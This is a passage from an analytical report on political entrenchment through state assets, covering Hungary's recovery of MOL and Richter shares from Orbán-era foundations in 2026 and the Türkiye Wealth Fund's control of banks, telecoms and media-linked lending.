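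In an interview that Portfolio reported on 2 December, Magyar said that Fidesz's allies had stolen the Hungarian people's money at MBH, that the state ought to own a majority of the bank, and that he hoped it would. Law firms were working on the case, but he would not say how. Cancelling the November 2025 sale would restore the state's stake to only 20%. Buying another 35% on the market would cost about 640 billion forints at the share price on the day of that sale, and most of the money would go to the people Magyar accuses. Otherwise the state must show in court that the owners acquired their shares unlawfully, which will be hard wherever Orbán's government approved the transaction.

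The state can also put pressure on the bank by moving state companies' accounts elsewhere. In the same week, MVM's retail company closed the MBH account into which customers paid their gas bills and moved the payments to Erste, an Austrian bank. According to Portfolio, similar decisions by state bodies may have contributed to the 8.6% fall in deposits by the end of September. MVM may have had good commercial reasons, and it had no duty to keep its money with Mészáros. But a government that wants to buy a bank gains when the bank's value falls, and this one controls some of the bank's largest customers.

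## The Hungarian foundations that held MOL and Richter shares

MBH's private owners still had their shares in December 2026, eight months after Fidesz lost the election. Orbán's governments had also given large stakes in the oil company MOL and the drug company Richter to public-interest foundations. The new government recovered the largest foundations' shares in less than five months because it had enough seats to change the constitution.

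A foundation has assets, a purpose and a board of trustees, but no shareholders. The trustees decide how to vote any shares it owns. Hungary's public-interest foundations, usually called KEKVAs after their Hungarian initials, ran universities, cultural institutions and training programmes. KESMA, which holds the pro-Fidesz newspapers, is a separate foundation.

### Trustees whom no minister could dismiss

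The preamble to the National Assembly's *Act IX of 2021 on public interest asset management foundations* refers to the foundations' "independence as private law actors from the government" and their need for long-term legal stability. The act made it very hard for a government to remove the trustees, but it did not limit whom a government could appoint as the first trustees.

A board of up to five trustees ran each foundation. Orbán's government chose the first trustees of the foundations it set up, and they generally served without a fixed term. Trustees could also hold any other office, including that of minister.

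The founder could keep the rights to choose trustees and change the founding deed, or transfer these founder's rights to the board of trustees. If the state transferred them to the board, it could never take them back, and the board could not give them to anyone else.

When a trustee left, the board of trustees and the supervisory board voted together on a successor, who needed the support of a majority of the remaining trustees. The founding deed could require a larger majority. Dismissals followed the same procedure, and the deed could restrict them further. If a seat stayed empty for 90 days, a court appointed someone proposed by an auditor, whom the founder had usually picked.

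Parliament could override these arrangements only with a two-thirds majority. In December 2020 Fidesz had amended the Fundamental Law, Hungary's constitution, so that any rules on creating, running or closing these foundations required a cardinal act, which needs the votes of two thirds of the members present. Under Act IX, a later law on these matters would not apply to a foundation unless the law was cardinal. If a government with an ordinary majority had passed a law abolishing the foundations, they could therefore lawfully have ignored it.

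The state kept two claims on the shares. It could buy back donated shares in listed companies, on terms set in each foundation's deed, and if a foundation closed, its company shares went back to whoever had donated them. But a new government could not close a foundation to recover the shares, because the state could not take away a foundation's public duties and the foundation could not give them up.

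### The holdings and the dividends

Three foundations together held 30.49% of MOL, about the same share as the Polish Treasury held in KGHM. But they had separate boards and formed a single bloc only if they voted the same way.

| Foundation | Stake | What happened on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college and training network close to Fidesz | 10% of MOL, 10% of Richter | The state took both |
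| MOL–New Europe Foundation | 10.49% of MOL | The state and MOL each took half |
| Maecenas Universitatis Corvini, which maintains Corvinus University in Budapest | 10% of MOL | It kept the shares |

MOL and the state gave equal numbers of shares to the MOL–New Europe Foundation in 2021. Its five trustees were the historian Mária Schmidt, the cultural official Szilárd Demeter, the soprano Erika Miklósa and two MOL executives, Oszkár Világi and György Bacsa. The two executives therefore helped decide how one of MOL's largest shareholders would vote on their own performance.

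The foundations received large dividends from the shares. In April 2026 MOL's shareholders approved a dividend of 300 forints a share from the 2025 profit, or about 75 billion forints (€205 million) for the three foundations. Richter's dividend added 12 billion forints for MCC. The foundations had to spend the income from state donations on their public duties and objectives, but the act's list of acceptable objectives ranged from higher education and health care to amateur sport and "national strategy".

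Dividends helped to maintain Corvinus University. The MOL–New Europe Foundation made its grants case by case. Székely (2026), writing for the news site 444, lists some of them. The foundation gave 11 billion forints to football academies outside Hungary, and it planned to spend 27 billion on paintings by the nineteenth-century artist Mihály Munkácsy and 20–25 billion on a museum of contemporary Central European art. It supported a festival run by MCC, which was already well funded, and turned down the foundation of János Áder, a former Fidesz president of Hungary. After 444 investigated the MOL foundation in 2024, the foundation filed a complaint against the site. In June 2026 the authorities opened an investigation at the foundation on suspicion of budget fraud.

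The EU objected more to who sat on the foundations' boards than to the grants. In December 2022 EU governments barred new funding commitments to Act IX foundations, and to the bodies they maintain, from programmes that the Commission manages directly or indirectly (the rule is quoted in a later Commission decision on Hungary). The Orbán government changed the law, but in December 2024 the Commission ruled that trustees' conflicts of interest remained, partly because the new rules did not cover every foundation. The foundations' universities stayed out of the Erasmus exchange scheme and the Horizon research programme, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian model-changed universities remain outside of the Erasmus and Horizon programmes* (2024).

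The exclusion mostly hurt students and researchers, who had not chosen the trustees. MCC could manage without EU grants because it received more than 36 billion forints a year from MOL and Richter at 2025 rates. The Orbán government kept the model for more than three years despite the exclusion, but the exclusion gave the next government a strong financial reason to give it up.

### How the new government took the shares back

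Magyar's government did not want the foundations to collect the dividend before it closed them. After talks with the government, MOL postponed the payment to all shareholders until the third quarter, according to Világgazdaság's *Döntött a Mol az állammal közös alapítványáról* (2026). Richter's arrangement was fairer to private investors. The company paid its other shareholders on time and delayed only the payment to its three large foundation shareholders, until 11 September at the latest, according to Világgazdaság's *A Mol után a Richterben is nagytulajdonos lett az állam* (2026).

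The state had only eight votes in MOL at this point, apart from the veto rights attached to a special share, so it did not secure the delay by voting. MOL's managers knew that the government could change the law, and they could not yet be sure who would be entitled to the money. A government with a large enough parliamentary majority can influence a company without owning much of it.

The timetable depended on EU money, for which the deadline was 31 August. Magyar reached a political agreement at the end of May, and a bill in June was meant to meet the conditions ("super milestones") for payments from the EU's recovery fund, according to D&T's *‘Super Milestones’ to Secure EU Funds* (2026). Estimates of the money at stake ranged from €10 billion to the €16.4 billion given in Origo's *Az Alkotmánybíróság döntött a kekvák ügyében, de Sulyok Tamásról még nem* (2026).

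Parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 15 June. The text, the Országgyűlés's *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhatodik módosítása* (2026) (Országgyűlés is the Hungarian name for the National Assembly), undid the protection in a few sentences:

- It repealed the clause that required a cardinal act, so an ordinary law could now regulate the foundations.
- It gave the founder's rights over every existing foundation to the state, including the right to close it.
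- When a foundation closed, anything the state had given it, along with the income from it and whatever had replaced it, would pass to the state free of charge.

The government's official reasons, published in Magyar Közlöny as *Végső előterjesztői indokolás Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhatodik módosításához* (2026), state that parliament had to create a special power in the constitution because the civil code's general provisions on foundations were not enough to close these ones. The assets would move only at closure, because moving them at once would have left working foundations in legal confusion.

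The same amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in total, counted from 1990, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. This makes the amendment harder to present as a technical measure, though it does not make the rules on foundations wrong.

Act XVIII of 2026, which took effect on 29 June, required foundations that did not run universities to close by 31 August. Private founders could take back their own contributions or carry on under ordinary foundation law. In July MOL's board decided not to continue the joint foundation. On 28 August MOL and the state agreed that MOL would take back nearly 43 million shares, along with about 40 billion forints in cash and bonds. In return, MOL promised to spend at least 10 billion forints over three years on causes such as education, children's medicine and sport.

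Meanwhile, members of parliament from Fidesz and its ally KDNP had asked the Constitutional Court to annul the clause on foundations. They accepted that parliament had followed the correct procedure. But they argued that the clause was an individual decision merely labelled a constitutional amendment, because it dealt with a closed list of existing institutions and attached a penalty to past events without a transition.

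On 13 August, Hungary's Constitutional Court rejected the petition without examining its merits (Alkotmánybíróság, 2026). Since 2013 the Fundamental Law has allowed the Court to review amendments only for breaches of procedure. The Court reasoned that parliament can fix a procedural fault by repeating the vote correctly, but that a repeat vote would not have answered the petitioners' objection. They were therefore objecting to the content, which the Court had no power to review. Fidesz itself had written that restriction after the Court struck down some of the party's constitutional provisions in 2012.

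Thirteen of the fifteen judges agreed. Tünde Handó and the Court's president, Péter Polt, dissented. Polt argued that the Court should first have decided what counts as an amendment, because a rule aimed at a particular person or institution may not be one (Világgazdaság, *Itt az indoklás*, 2026). This is a reasonable point, since without such a test a two-thirds majority can put any individual decision beyond review by writing it into the constitution. But to apply one, the Court would have had to invent a limit that the text of the constitution rules out.

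The foundations closed on 31 August. The state's votes in MOL rose from 8 to 124,920,950, or 15.24%, according to Világgazdaság's *Hivatalos tőzsdei bejelentést tett a Mol szerda este*. Its effective share of the vote is about 16.4%, because the shares MOL now owns in itself carry no votes. The state also received MCC's 18,637,486 Richter shares. With the delayed dividends, it could expect 39.47 billion forints from MOL and 12 billion from Richter.

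### How much the state recovered

The prime minister's office valued the public assets returning to the state at 1,284 billion forints (€3.5 billion). Three foundations had managed three quarters of that amount, according to Grica's *Megszűnik 16 alapítvány* (2026). CMS's *Hungary strengthens transparency and anti-corruption in bid for EU funds* (2026) cites higher estimates of about 3,000 billion forints.

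Most of the gap probably comes from a difference in scope. The lower figure covers the foundations that closed in August, while the estimates that CMS cites appear to include the university foundations, which have until August 2027. If so, about 1,700 billion forints remain to be recovered. But neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, and some of the gap may come from the difference between book values and market prices.

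The MOL shares offer a partial check. At the 31 August price of 5,055 forints, the state's new stake was worth about 630 billion forints, half of the official total. The 10% that the Corvinus foundation kept was worth about 414 billion, a quarter of what would remain. The shares that MOL took back were worth another 217 billion, but they were never public property and should not count in either figure.

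Reports also differ on how many foundations closed. Grica counts 16, while the Budapest court struck 14 off its register, according to Népszava's *Tizennégy kekvát törölt a Fővárosi Törvényszék, vége az MCC-nek* (2026). The other two were probably on the registers of courts elsewhere. In late September, the company court was still transferring the foundations' stakes in about 40 companies to the state.

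The government already exercises the founder's rights in the university foundations. Until the foundations close, trustees must be chosen by open competition and vetted by the State Audit Office, and may serve at most two four-year terms. The finance minister votes the state's 15.24% of MOL, and the government now has a say in who votes the Corvinus foundation's 10%. Parliament still has to pass a law on what replaces the foundations, including how to fund Corvinus University if it loses a dividend of about 25 billion forints a year.

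### Protection from politics, or from the voters

Fidesz presented the foundations as a way to free universities and culture from daily politics, and the argument has some merit. A university that lives on dividends doesn't have to negotiate its budget with the government every year, and trustees whom no minister can dismiss are freer to oppose one. Some trustees were not politicians, such as Ferenc Krausz, a Nobel laureate in physics who chaired a foundation for advanced research. The MOL–New Europe trustees also did not approve every request from the foundation of Áder, a former Fidesz politician.

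The choice of trustees is strong evidence against this account. Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (no relation), chaired MCC. János Lázár chaired the Foundation for the Land of the Next Generation while he was minister for construction and transport, so that foundation could not have been independent of the government. The same trustees would have kept their seats after an election defeat, and the foundations would have become independent of the government just as Fidesz lost control of it.

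A government that wanted neutral boards had other rules to choose from. Act IX allowed a founding deed to give outside bodies the right to nominate trustees, but did not require it. Parliament could have set fixed terms, required open competitions and barred serving politicians, and the 2026 act introduced the first two within weeks. The timing is also suggestive, because parliament passed Act IX in spring 2021, a year before an election that the main opposition parties were preparing to fight together.

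The evidence of entrenchment is strong for MCC and the MOL–New Europe Foundation, which had little need of MOL votes to do their work. It is more mixed for Corvinus, because a university benefits from a steady income, but the government could have kept the endowment and changed only how the board was appointed.

Under Tisza's solution, the MOL and Richter shares went to the finance ministry, as Népszava's *Szétosztották a minisztériumok között a megszüntetett alapítványoktól államosított vagyont* reports. They are ordinary state shares again, so whoever is minister controls them. That restores accountability to voters, but a future government could use their votes to reward its allies, or give the shares away again if it also wins two thirds of the seats.

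### If Tisza had won an ordinary majority

A constitutional amendment needs the votes of 133 of the 199 members of parliament, so Fidesz and its ally would have needed 67 seats to block one on their own. Their petition to the Court had the backing of 51 members. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law in 2011 in ways that favour the largest party, which made it more likely that whoever defeated Fidesz would win enough seats to undo its work. A narrower defeat would have left the trustees in place.

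An ordinary majority would have had only weak options. It could have used the state's option to buy back the shares, but it would have had to pay whatever the founding deeds specified. It could have waited for trustees to leave, but the remaining trustees would have chosen their successors. Prosecutors could have investigated grants, as they did at the MOL–New Europe Foundation, but a conviction would have removed individuals and left the structure intact. The asset recovery office would not have existed in the same form, because its independence also rests on a constitutional amendment.

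The EU would have kept up its pressure, and some university trustees might have agreed to leave in exchange for access to Erasmus and Horizon. MCC's trustees would have had little reason to leave. They could have kept voting MCC's 10% stakes in MOL and Richter and spending the dividends on training and publishing for Fidesz's side while the party was in opposition.

Ordinary company law, which Tusk's government had used to take over TVP, would have helped even less. Nobody owned shares in the Hungarian foundations, so a minister had none to vote, and the state had permanently given up its rights as founder.

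A law that Tisza passed later in the year shows how an ordinary act might have fared. On 3 November parliament took 26 hours to adopt an act on the protection of state assets, aimed mainly at MBH and 4iG. It let investors holding 60% of the units in a private fund replace the fund's manager, which the state had been unable to do. President András Baka sent the act to the Constitutional Court, which found parts of it unconstitutional in December, according to Világgazdaság's *Borított az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026). The act did not give replaced managers enough time to prepare or compensate them for justified costs, and it exempted some funds without a majority state holding from the duty to make a takeover offer.

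The Court also held that restoring control over state assets is a legitimate aim that can justify limits on property rights. A more careful act might therefore have survived. But an ordinary act on the foundations would first have had to get past the two-thirds majority requirement, and then faced a review of its content that the amendment avoided.

The two-thirds majority that recovered the shares could also change the membership of the Constitutional Court, which reviewed its laws. In July it ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, removed a constitutional judge, Csaba Hende, and restored an age limit of 70, which required Polt and three other judges to leave the Court on 1 September. Those four were still sitting when the Court ruled on the foundations in August. The rule the Court applied was clear enough to explain the result without any suspicion of pressure, and Polt dissented even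 though he was one of the judges who had to leave.

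## Turkey's wealth fund, state banks and the media

Orbán's government put company shares into foundations that its successor could take control of only with a two-thirds majority, whereas Erdoğan's government put Turkey's most valuable state companies into a fund chaired by the sitting president. A new president from another party would therefore almost immediately control the largest state banks, the national airline and two of the country's three mobile phone operators. The AKP has governed since 2002, so nobody knows how such a handover would go. The closest precedent is Istanbul, where the opposition won control of the city and its companies in 2019.

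### A fund for companies the state already owned

Turkey founded the Türkiye Wealth Fund on 26 August 2016, six weeks after the failed coup. Most sovereign wealth funds invest a surplus, often from oil, but Turkey had no surplus and put state companies into its fund instead. The founding act, Law No. 6741, gives the fund four purposes: deepening the capital markets, making use of public assets, raising outside money and joining large strategic investments.

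The fund holds the assets, and a legally separate joint-stock company manages them. The company's capital is only 50 million lira, and the state privatisation agency owns all of it. The company can trade shares in Turkey and abroad, borrow without the usual official permits and pledge the fund's assets as security.

The 2016 law let the cabinet transfer surplus public assets and companies awaiting privatisation to the wealth fund. An emergency decree of January 2017 extended this to the state's shares in almost any company. In February the cabinet used the new power to transfer the Treasury's shares in Ziraat (the largest state bank), the pipeline company BOTAŞ and others. It also moved 3 billion lira from the defence industry's support fund to the wealth fund for three months, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Treasury's Shares in Public Companies Transferred to Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Parliament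 approved the decree a year after the transfers.

The fund did little for its first two years. Officials disagreed about its purpose, according to Fortune's *Turkey's Autocratic President Has Named a New Chair of Its Sovereign Wealth* (2018). Some wanted to increase the value of its companies, others to support the markets in a crisis, and others to borrow against its assets. Erdoğan dismissed the first chairman, Mehmet Bostan, in September 2017. A year later he became chairman himself, appointed his son-in-law, finance minister Berat Albayrak, as his deputy, and replaced the management.

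Erdoğan said he took over the fund because it had missed its targets and could not go on as it was, according to DW's *Erdogan names himself head of state wealth fund* (2018). Muharrem İnce, who had lost that year's presidential election to him, replied that the man who had captured the state had now taken its companies prisoner. Erdoğan was right that the fund had underperformed, but he also hired an experienced general manager, Zafer Sönmez, from Malaysia's state investment company. That dealt with the problem, so the president did not need to chair the board.

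Albayrak left in November 2020, shortly after resigning as finance minister. Erdoğan was still chairman in late 2025. Türkiye Wealth Fund's *2024 Integrated Annual Report* quotes the rule that the president of the Republic is the chair, so his position does not depend on his having appointed himself in 2018. The president also appoints the other directors and the chief executive, approves the three-year investment plan and decides which state assets to transfer to the fund.

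### Who audits the president's fund

Turkey's Court of Accounts audits public bodies for parliament, but the 2016 law exempted the fund and the companies it sets up. Instead, according to Mondaq's *Turkey Introduces Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a private firm audits the accounts, then at least three government-appointed specialists review the accounts and activities, and finally parliament's Planning and Budget Commission discusses the reports.

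The Constitutional Court reviewed this arrangement in January 2018. The challengers argued that the fund consisted entirely of public assets, so parliament had to check it through its own auditor, and that it was a second treasury outside the budget. According to the Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press Release of the Decision on Certain Provisions Concerning Turkey Wealth Fund* (2018), the judges answered that the fund received no direct money from the general budget, needed to act as fast as the market and still faced three stages of audit. They also held that parliament was free to choose an auditor other than its own.

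A Turkish legal study, *Türkiye Varlık Fonu Yönetimi Anonim Şirketi'nin hukuki durumu ve denetimi*, also argues that the fund's exemption from state audit was meant to speed up decisions, and that independent auditors who follow international standards may improve on the old system. State auditors are not necessarily better than a large accounting firm at reading a bank's balance sheet.

But the second stage changed within months of the ruling. In January 2018 the prime minister chose the specialists and the cabinet received their report. Both roles passed to the president in July, when Turkey abolished the post of prime minister. He became the fund's chairman in September, and since then he has appointed the specialists who review his own fund and received their report.

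The third stage has slowed. The specialists' deadline moved from June to August and then, in March 2025, to November. Parliament's commission used to discuss the previous year's accounts in October and now has until the end of the following January. It reviewed the 2024 accounts in January 2026, almost 13 months after the year ended. By law, the presidency can send the reports as late as the end of December, which would leave members one month to read the accounts of the country's largest group of companies.

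Minutes of one Grand National Assembly of Türkiye session record members' objections that the reports came late and that the fund was breaking its own audit law. Even the commission's chairman, Mehmet Muş of the AKP, said the fund needed to work on the timetable. A bill in the assembly would have made the Court of Accounts carry out its own audit of the fund and report to parliament. The Türkiye Wealth Fund says in its *Newsletter January–June 2026* (2026) that members received detailed information about performance and strategy, in line with transparency and accountability.

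### Rules that do not apply

The fund and the companies it sets up pay no income or corporation tax, and creditors cannot seize the fund's assets. The fund and these companies are also exempt from the public procurement laws, the civil service rules and the privatisation law. Originally, they were also exempt from the competition law and the law that requires official advertising to go to newspapers through a public agency.

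In April 2020 parliament added two more exemptions, which Mondaq's *Provisions Regarding the Turkey Wealth Fund Under the Law No 7244* describes. Turkish law normally requires anyone who buys control of a listed company to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The amendment excused the fund from this requirement. It also removed the fund's liability under the section of the commercial code that protects a company from a dominant shareholder who abuses its power. Both rules protect private investors in companies with a controlling owner. Two months later, the fund agreed to buy control of Turkcell.

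The Constitutional Court annulled the two sentences added by the 2020 amendment only in June 2023, after the fund had bought Turkcell and Türk Telekom, and its annulments are not retroactive. In June 2025 the court annulled further exemptions from 2022. Parliament passed a replacement in January 2026 that again puts the fund's companies under private law and outside the rules for public bodies.

The new text is narrower in two ways. The competition and capital markets laws appear to apply again, although an older sentence in the act still lists them among the exemptions. The text also covers only companies that the fund founded or in which it bought more than half of the capital. Read literally, that includes Türk Telekom but leaves out Ziraat, which the state transferred to the fund without payment, and Turkcell, of which the fund owns about a quarter. The Court has limited the fund more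 than critics of Turkish courts might expect, but only years after the exemptions had served their purpose.

### What the fund holds

In late November 2026 the Türkiye Wealth Fund listed 36 companies in seven sectors, along with real estate and the licences for the national lottery and horse-race betting. The table shows the most important companies, with the fund's shares as of September 2025 except for the carmaker Togg, which the fund joined in December 2026.

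| Company | Business | Fund's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ziraat | Bank | 100% |
| Halkbank | Bank | 91.49% |
| Vakıfbank | Bank | 73.26% |
| Borsa İstanbul | Stock exchange | 80.60% |
| BOTAŞ | Pipelines and gas | 100% |
| Turkish Petroleum | Oil and gas | 100% |
| Türk Altın (formerly Koza-İpek) | Mining | 100% |
| Türk Telekom | Fixed and mobile telecoms | 61.68% |
| Turkish Airlines | Airline | 49.12% |
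| Togg | Electric cars | 35% |
| Turkcell | Mobile telecoms | 26.20% |

The Türkiye Wealth Fund was still growing in 2026. According to its *Disclosures*, it took over the port of İzmir in August and two state-owned Islamic banks in November, but it also sold 5% of the insurer Türkiye Sigorta to foreign investors that year.

The chief executive, Salim Arda Ermut, told parliament that the fund's assets were worth $360 billion at the end of 2024, which put it among the world's ten largest sovereign funds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye Wealth Fund's investments since inception reach $18 billion*. That ranking overstates the fund's wealth, because about 73% of its assets belong to banks and other financial companies, which owe most of that money to depositors and other creditors. The fund's equity, the part left after debts, was about 2 trillion lira out of 12.7 trillion, or roughly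 $57 billion. An oil fund without debts would have equity nearly equal to its assets.

Al-Monitor called the fund a "parallel budget" for an indebted government because it raised money by borrowing instead of investing savings. The fund took a €1 billion loan with a Treasury guarantee the year before it bought into Turkcell. The fund says that in March 2025 it borrowed €837 million and $285 million from 20 banks, its first borrowing without a guarantee. Lenders may now trust its accounts, or they may expect the Treasury to rescue a fund that holds three state banks.

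### Turkcell

Turkcell, Turkey's largest mobile operator, had 47 million customers in 2020. Its main shareholders, the Swedish company Telia, the Turkish group Çukurova and the Russian-founded investor LetterOne, had disputed control of the company since 2005. In June 2020 the fund agreed to end the dispute by becoming the largest shareholder, with 26.2%.

Daily Sabah's *Done deal* (2020) sets out the terms on which the wealth fund took control of Turkcell. Telia sold its indirect 24.02% stake for $530 million, Çukurova also left, and LetterOne took a direct stake of 24.8%. Private investors kept 49%. The fund holds the other 26.2%, which includes a block equal to 15% of the company that carries the right to choose five of the nine directors, a majority of the board. LetterOne has almost as many shares as the fund but must compete with other shareholders for the remaining four seats.

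Shareholders changed the articles of association in October 2020 to make this possible. Turkcell announced that the fund was about to become "the majority shareholder", but the fund would control the board without holding most of the shares. A Polish minister with 30% of a company needs low turnout to elect a majority of the supervisory board. The Turkish fund can choose most of Turkcell's board even if every other shareholder attends and votes against it, as long as it keeps its special shares.

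The fund spent about $1.8 billion in total, of which it borrowed about $1.6 billion from Ziraat. Hüseyin Aydın, who ran Ziraat, had joined the fund's board in 2018. Ziraat may have checked whether the loan was sound, as a private bank would have had to, but it was lending to the fund that owned it.

There were good reasons for the deal. Telia's chief executive, Allison Kirkby, said it ended a long deadlock and reduced risk, though analysts at the Norwegian bank DNB put the price at less than half the shares' market value. The fund promised to keep the dividend policy and said minority shareholders would be better off because they could now elect four directors. Turkcell's share price rose 5.8% that morning. But because of the April exemption, the holders of the 49% had no right to a buyout offer when control changed.

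Turkuvaz, the media group that grew out of the Sabah–ATV purchase described below, publishes *Daily Sabah*. The newspaper's article on Turkcell quotes the buyer, the seller and the seller's analysts but no critics. The terms of the deal come from the fund's press release, so they don't depend on the article.

### Who runs Turkcell

Several of Turkcell's directors since 2020 have had close ties to the government. Duvar English's *Turkish GSM operator Turkcell appoints pro-gov't rector of Boğaziçi University* names Ayşe Nur Bahçekapılı, a former AKP member of parliament, and Naci İnci, whose appointment as rector of Boğaziçi had angered staff and students. Turkcell's *Board of Directors* lists İnci as an independent member, and he may well have no business ties to the fund, but Erdoğan made him rector and chairs the fund that controls the board. Ermut, the fund's chief executive, joined the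 board in May 2024.

In 2023 Turkcell's chief executive, Murat Erkan, left abruptly and without explanation after more than 15 years at the company. Mobile World Live reported that Bülent Aksu, a former deputy finance minister, replaced him. Aksu was not simply a political appointee, as he had worked in finance for more than 25 years and had been Turkcell's finance director. Ali Taha Koç, who succeeded him later that year, had run the president's digital transformation office.

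However, the government had influence at Turkcell before it owned shares. When the shareholders' dispute paralysed the board in 2013, the capital markets regulator appointed directors, including two former AKP ministers, Atilla Koç and Hilmi Güler. Aksu was already chairman in October 2020, before the fund acquired its shares. This influence had depended on a regulator and on a dispute that might end, and the purchase turned it into a permanent right.

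The fund later considered selling its Turkcell shares. People involved told Bloomberg that some fund officials opposed a sale because they regarded Turkcell as strategic, and that Erdoğan would probably make the final decision, Daily Sabah reported. In December 2026 Turkcell instead helped the fund buy into Togg, a carmaker that a consortium of companies had founded after Erdoğan called for a Turkish car. According to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's wealth fund officially largest shareholder in EV maker Togg* (2026), the fund bought 35% of Togg and Turkcell raised its own stake from 23% to 34%.

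The fund and Turkcell together own 69% of Togg, but because the fund owns only 26.2% of Turkcell, its economic interest in Togg is about 44%. Private shareholders therefore provided nearly three quarters of the money for Turkcell's part of the purchase, much as PZU's private shareholders paid for most of its stakes in Polish banks. The industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said having the fund as an owner would put Togg on a stronger footing. The sellers seem to have been glad to leave, and one of them, Vestel, planned to use at least 90% of its proceeds to repay debt.

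### Türk Telekom

The state privatised Türk Telekom, the former telephone monopoly, in 2005 and kept a minority stake and a golden share. The buyer, a company belonging to Lebanon's Hariri family, borrowed $4.75 billion in 2013 against its 55% stake and failed to repay. Its creditors, including Akbank, Garanti BBVA and İş Bankası, took the shares in 2018 through a company set up for the purpose. In March 2022 the wealth fund agreed to buy them for $1.65 billion, according to Duvar English's *Turkey Wealth Fund signs deal to buy 55 percent of Türk Telekom's*. The fund already held 6.68% and now owns 61.68%.

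Ermut, the fund's chief executive since 2021, said the purchase would strengthen the country's telecoms infrastructure. The company's concession to run the fixed network was due to end in 2026, which was another reason to settle who owned the company. The banks also needed a buyer, and few investors would have paid a good price for an operator that might lose its network in four years.

The opposition Republican People's Party (CHP) attacked the deal. Özgür Özel said that the state had enriched the Hariris and was now spending 25 billion lira to buy back what it had once owned. His colleague Engin Altay asked where the fund would find the money and said it produced more debt than resources. Altay had a point, since the fund borrowed to pay for the shares and refinanced the loan in April 2025. Özel's complaint applies more to the 2005 privatisation and the supervision of its buyer, because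 by 2022 the money had gone and the state could only decide whether to buy the shares back.

Ministers had influence at Türk Telekom too before the purchase. Hürriyet Daily News' *Deputy ministers appointed to Türk Telekom board after two members resign* reported that two deputy transport ministers joined the board in 2018, one of them the former head of the telecoms regulator. The present board includes a former senior finance ministry official, according to the company's *Board of Directors*.

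The most striking appointment came in October 2025, when Ebubekir Şahin became chief executive of Türk Telekom, which runs the country's main fixed network. He had chaired RTÜK, the broadcasting regulator, which repeatedly fined channels critical of the government. According to Türk Telekom's *Senior Management*, he also sat on the board of Halkbank, a state bank, from 2020 to 2026, and has represented the government since 2019 at the agency that distributes official advertising to newspapers.

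There is little evidence that any of this changed telephone services. The fund now controls two of the three mobile operators, which ought to worry competition authorities, especially as the law exempted the fund from their rules when it made both purchases. But high inflation makes it hard to tell from prices whether the two companies compete less. When Erkan left Turkcell, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst was concerned about whether it would keep leading the market in raising tariffs, which doesn't suggest that investors expected it to charge too much.

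State ownership of telecoms networks probably added little to Erdoğan's power to censor either, because the telecoms regulator can order any operator, including the privately owned Vodafone, to block a website.

### Newspapers bought with state loans

Turkey's state banks affected the media more than its telephone companies did. They helped businessmen allied with the government buy two of the country's largest media groups, as Hungary's state banks later helped finance purchases by Orbán's friends.

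In 2007 Turkey's deposit insurance fund (SDIF, or TMSF in Turkish) seized *Sabah*, one of the biggest dailies, and the television channel ATV over the debts of a previous owner whose bank had failed. The fund repays savers when a bank collapses and recovers what it can from the bank's owners. It auctioned the two outlets to the only bidder, Çalık Holding, for $1.1 billion. In 2008 the state-owned banks Halkbank and Vakıfbank lent Çalık about $750 million, more than two thirds of the price. Çalık's chief executive was Berat Albayrak, Erdoğan's son-in-law.

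The second group belonged to Aydın Doğan, whose *Hürriyet*, Kanal D and CNN Türk were central to the mainstream press. In March 2018, three months before the presidential election, he agreed to sell the group for about $900 million to Demirören, a conglomerate close to the government. According to press reports, Ziraat lent Demirören about $675 million. The wealth fund had owned Ziraat for a year by then, although Erdoğan did not yet chair the fund.

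Supporters of the deals could say that the deposit insurance fund had a duty to sell what it seized, that other companies were free to bid, that Doğan was over eighty and sold of his own accord, and that banks everywhere lend for takeovers. The CHP argued that Ziraat, whose name means agriculture, ought to lend to farmers. A more serious objection is that Doğan's consent in 2018 followed almost a decade of pressure. His group received a tax fine of around $2.5 billion in 2009, after its newspapers had reported on a charity scandal that embarrassed the AKP, and in 2011 he sold two dailies, *Milliyet* and *Vatan*, to Demirören.

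*Sabah* became one of the government's most loyal newspapers. At *Hürriyet*, Demirören dismissed about 45 journalists in autumn 2019, and the editor-in-chief left soon afterwards. The CHP began boycotting CNN Türk in early 2020. These events are good evidence of who controlled the newsrooms by then, but they don't show how much of the change was due to the new owner rather than to years of arrests, fines and fear, which had already made *Hürriyet* more cautious under Doğan.

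Members of parliament who question the wealth fund's managers suspect that state companies also support friendly outlets by advertising in them. Veli Ağbaba of the CHP raised the three state banks' newspaper advertisements and Turkish Airlines' choice of television channels and newspapers, according to commission minutes of the Grand National Assembly. Parliament could ask how much each outlet received, but Ağbaba complained that the companies' managers did not attend the session.

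The loans gave the state no shares in the newspapers, so a new government could not dismiss *Hürriyet*'s editor as Orlen's new management dismissed editors at Polska Press. It would still control Ziraat through the wealth fund, which the new president would chair. If Demirören still owed Ziraat money, the bank could refuse to refinance the loan. A refusal could ruin a hostile publisher before an election, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was a political decision or sound banking.

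### Companies under trustees

After 2015 the state gained control of many more companies through trustees (*kayyum*), without buying anything. A trustee takes over a company's management during a criminal case, while the owners keep legal title to their shares but can't use them. The trustee's power comes from a court or a decree and ought to end with the case, whereas a shareholder's power comes from company law and lasts until the shareholder sells.

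In October 2015 a court put trustees in charge of the Koza-İpek group, which the government regarded as a source of money for the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, a former ally of the AKP. Police forced their way into the group's television stations, Bugün and Kanaltürk, four days before a general election, and both stations later closed. In March 2016 trustees took over *Zaman*, the Gülen movement's daily, which began to support the government within days. After the coup attempt, which the government blames on Gülen, an emergency decree made the deposit insurance fund the trustee. At the peak, the fund ran about a thousand companies.

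The government argues that a company suspected of financing a coup cannot stay in its owners' hands while courts examine the case, and that a professional trustee protects its employees and suppliers better than freezing its accounts would. This argument is reasonable for a mining company but much weaker for a newspaper, because a trustee who changes the editorial line destroys what readers valued, and a later acquittal can't restore the election coverage they missed.

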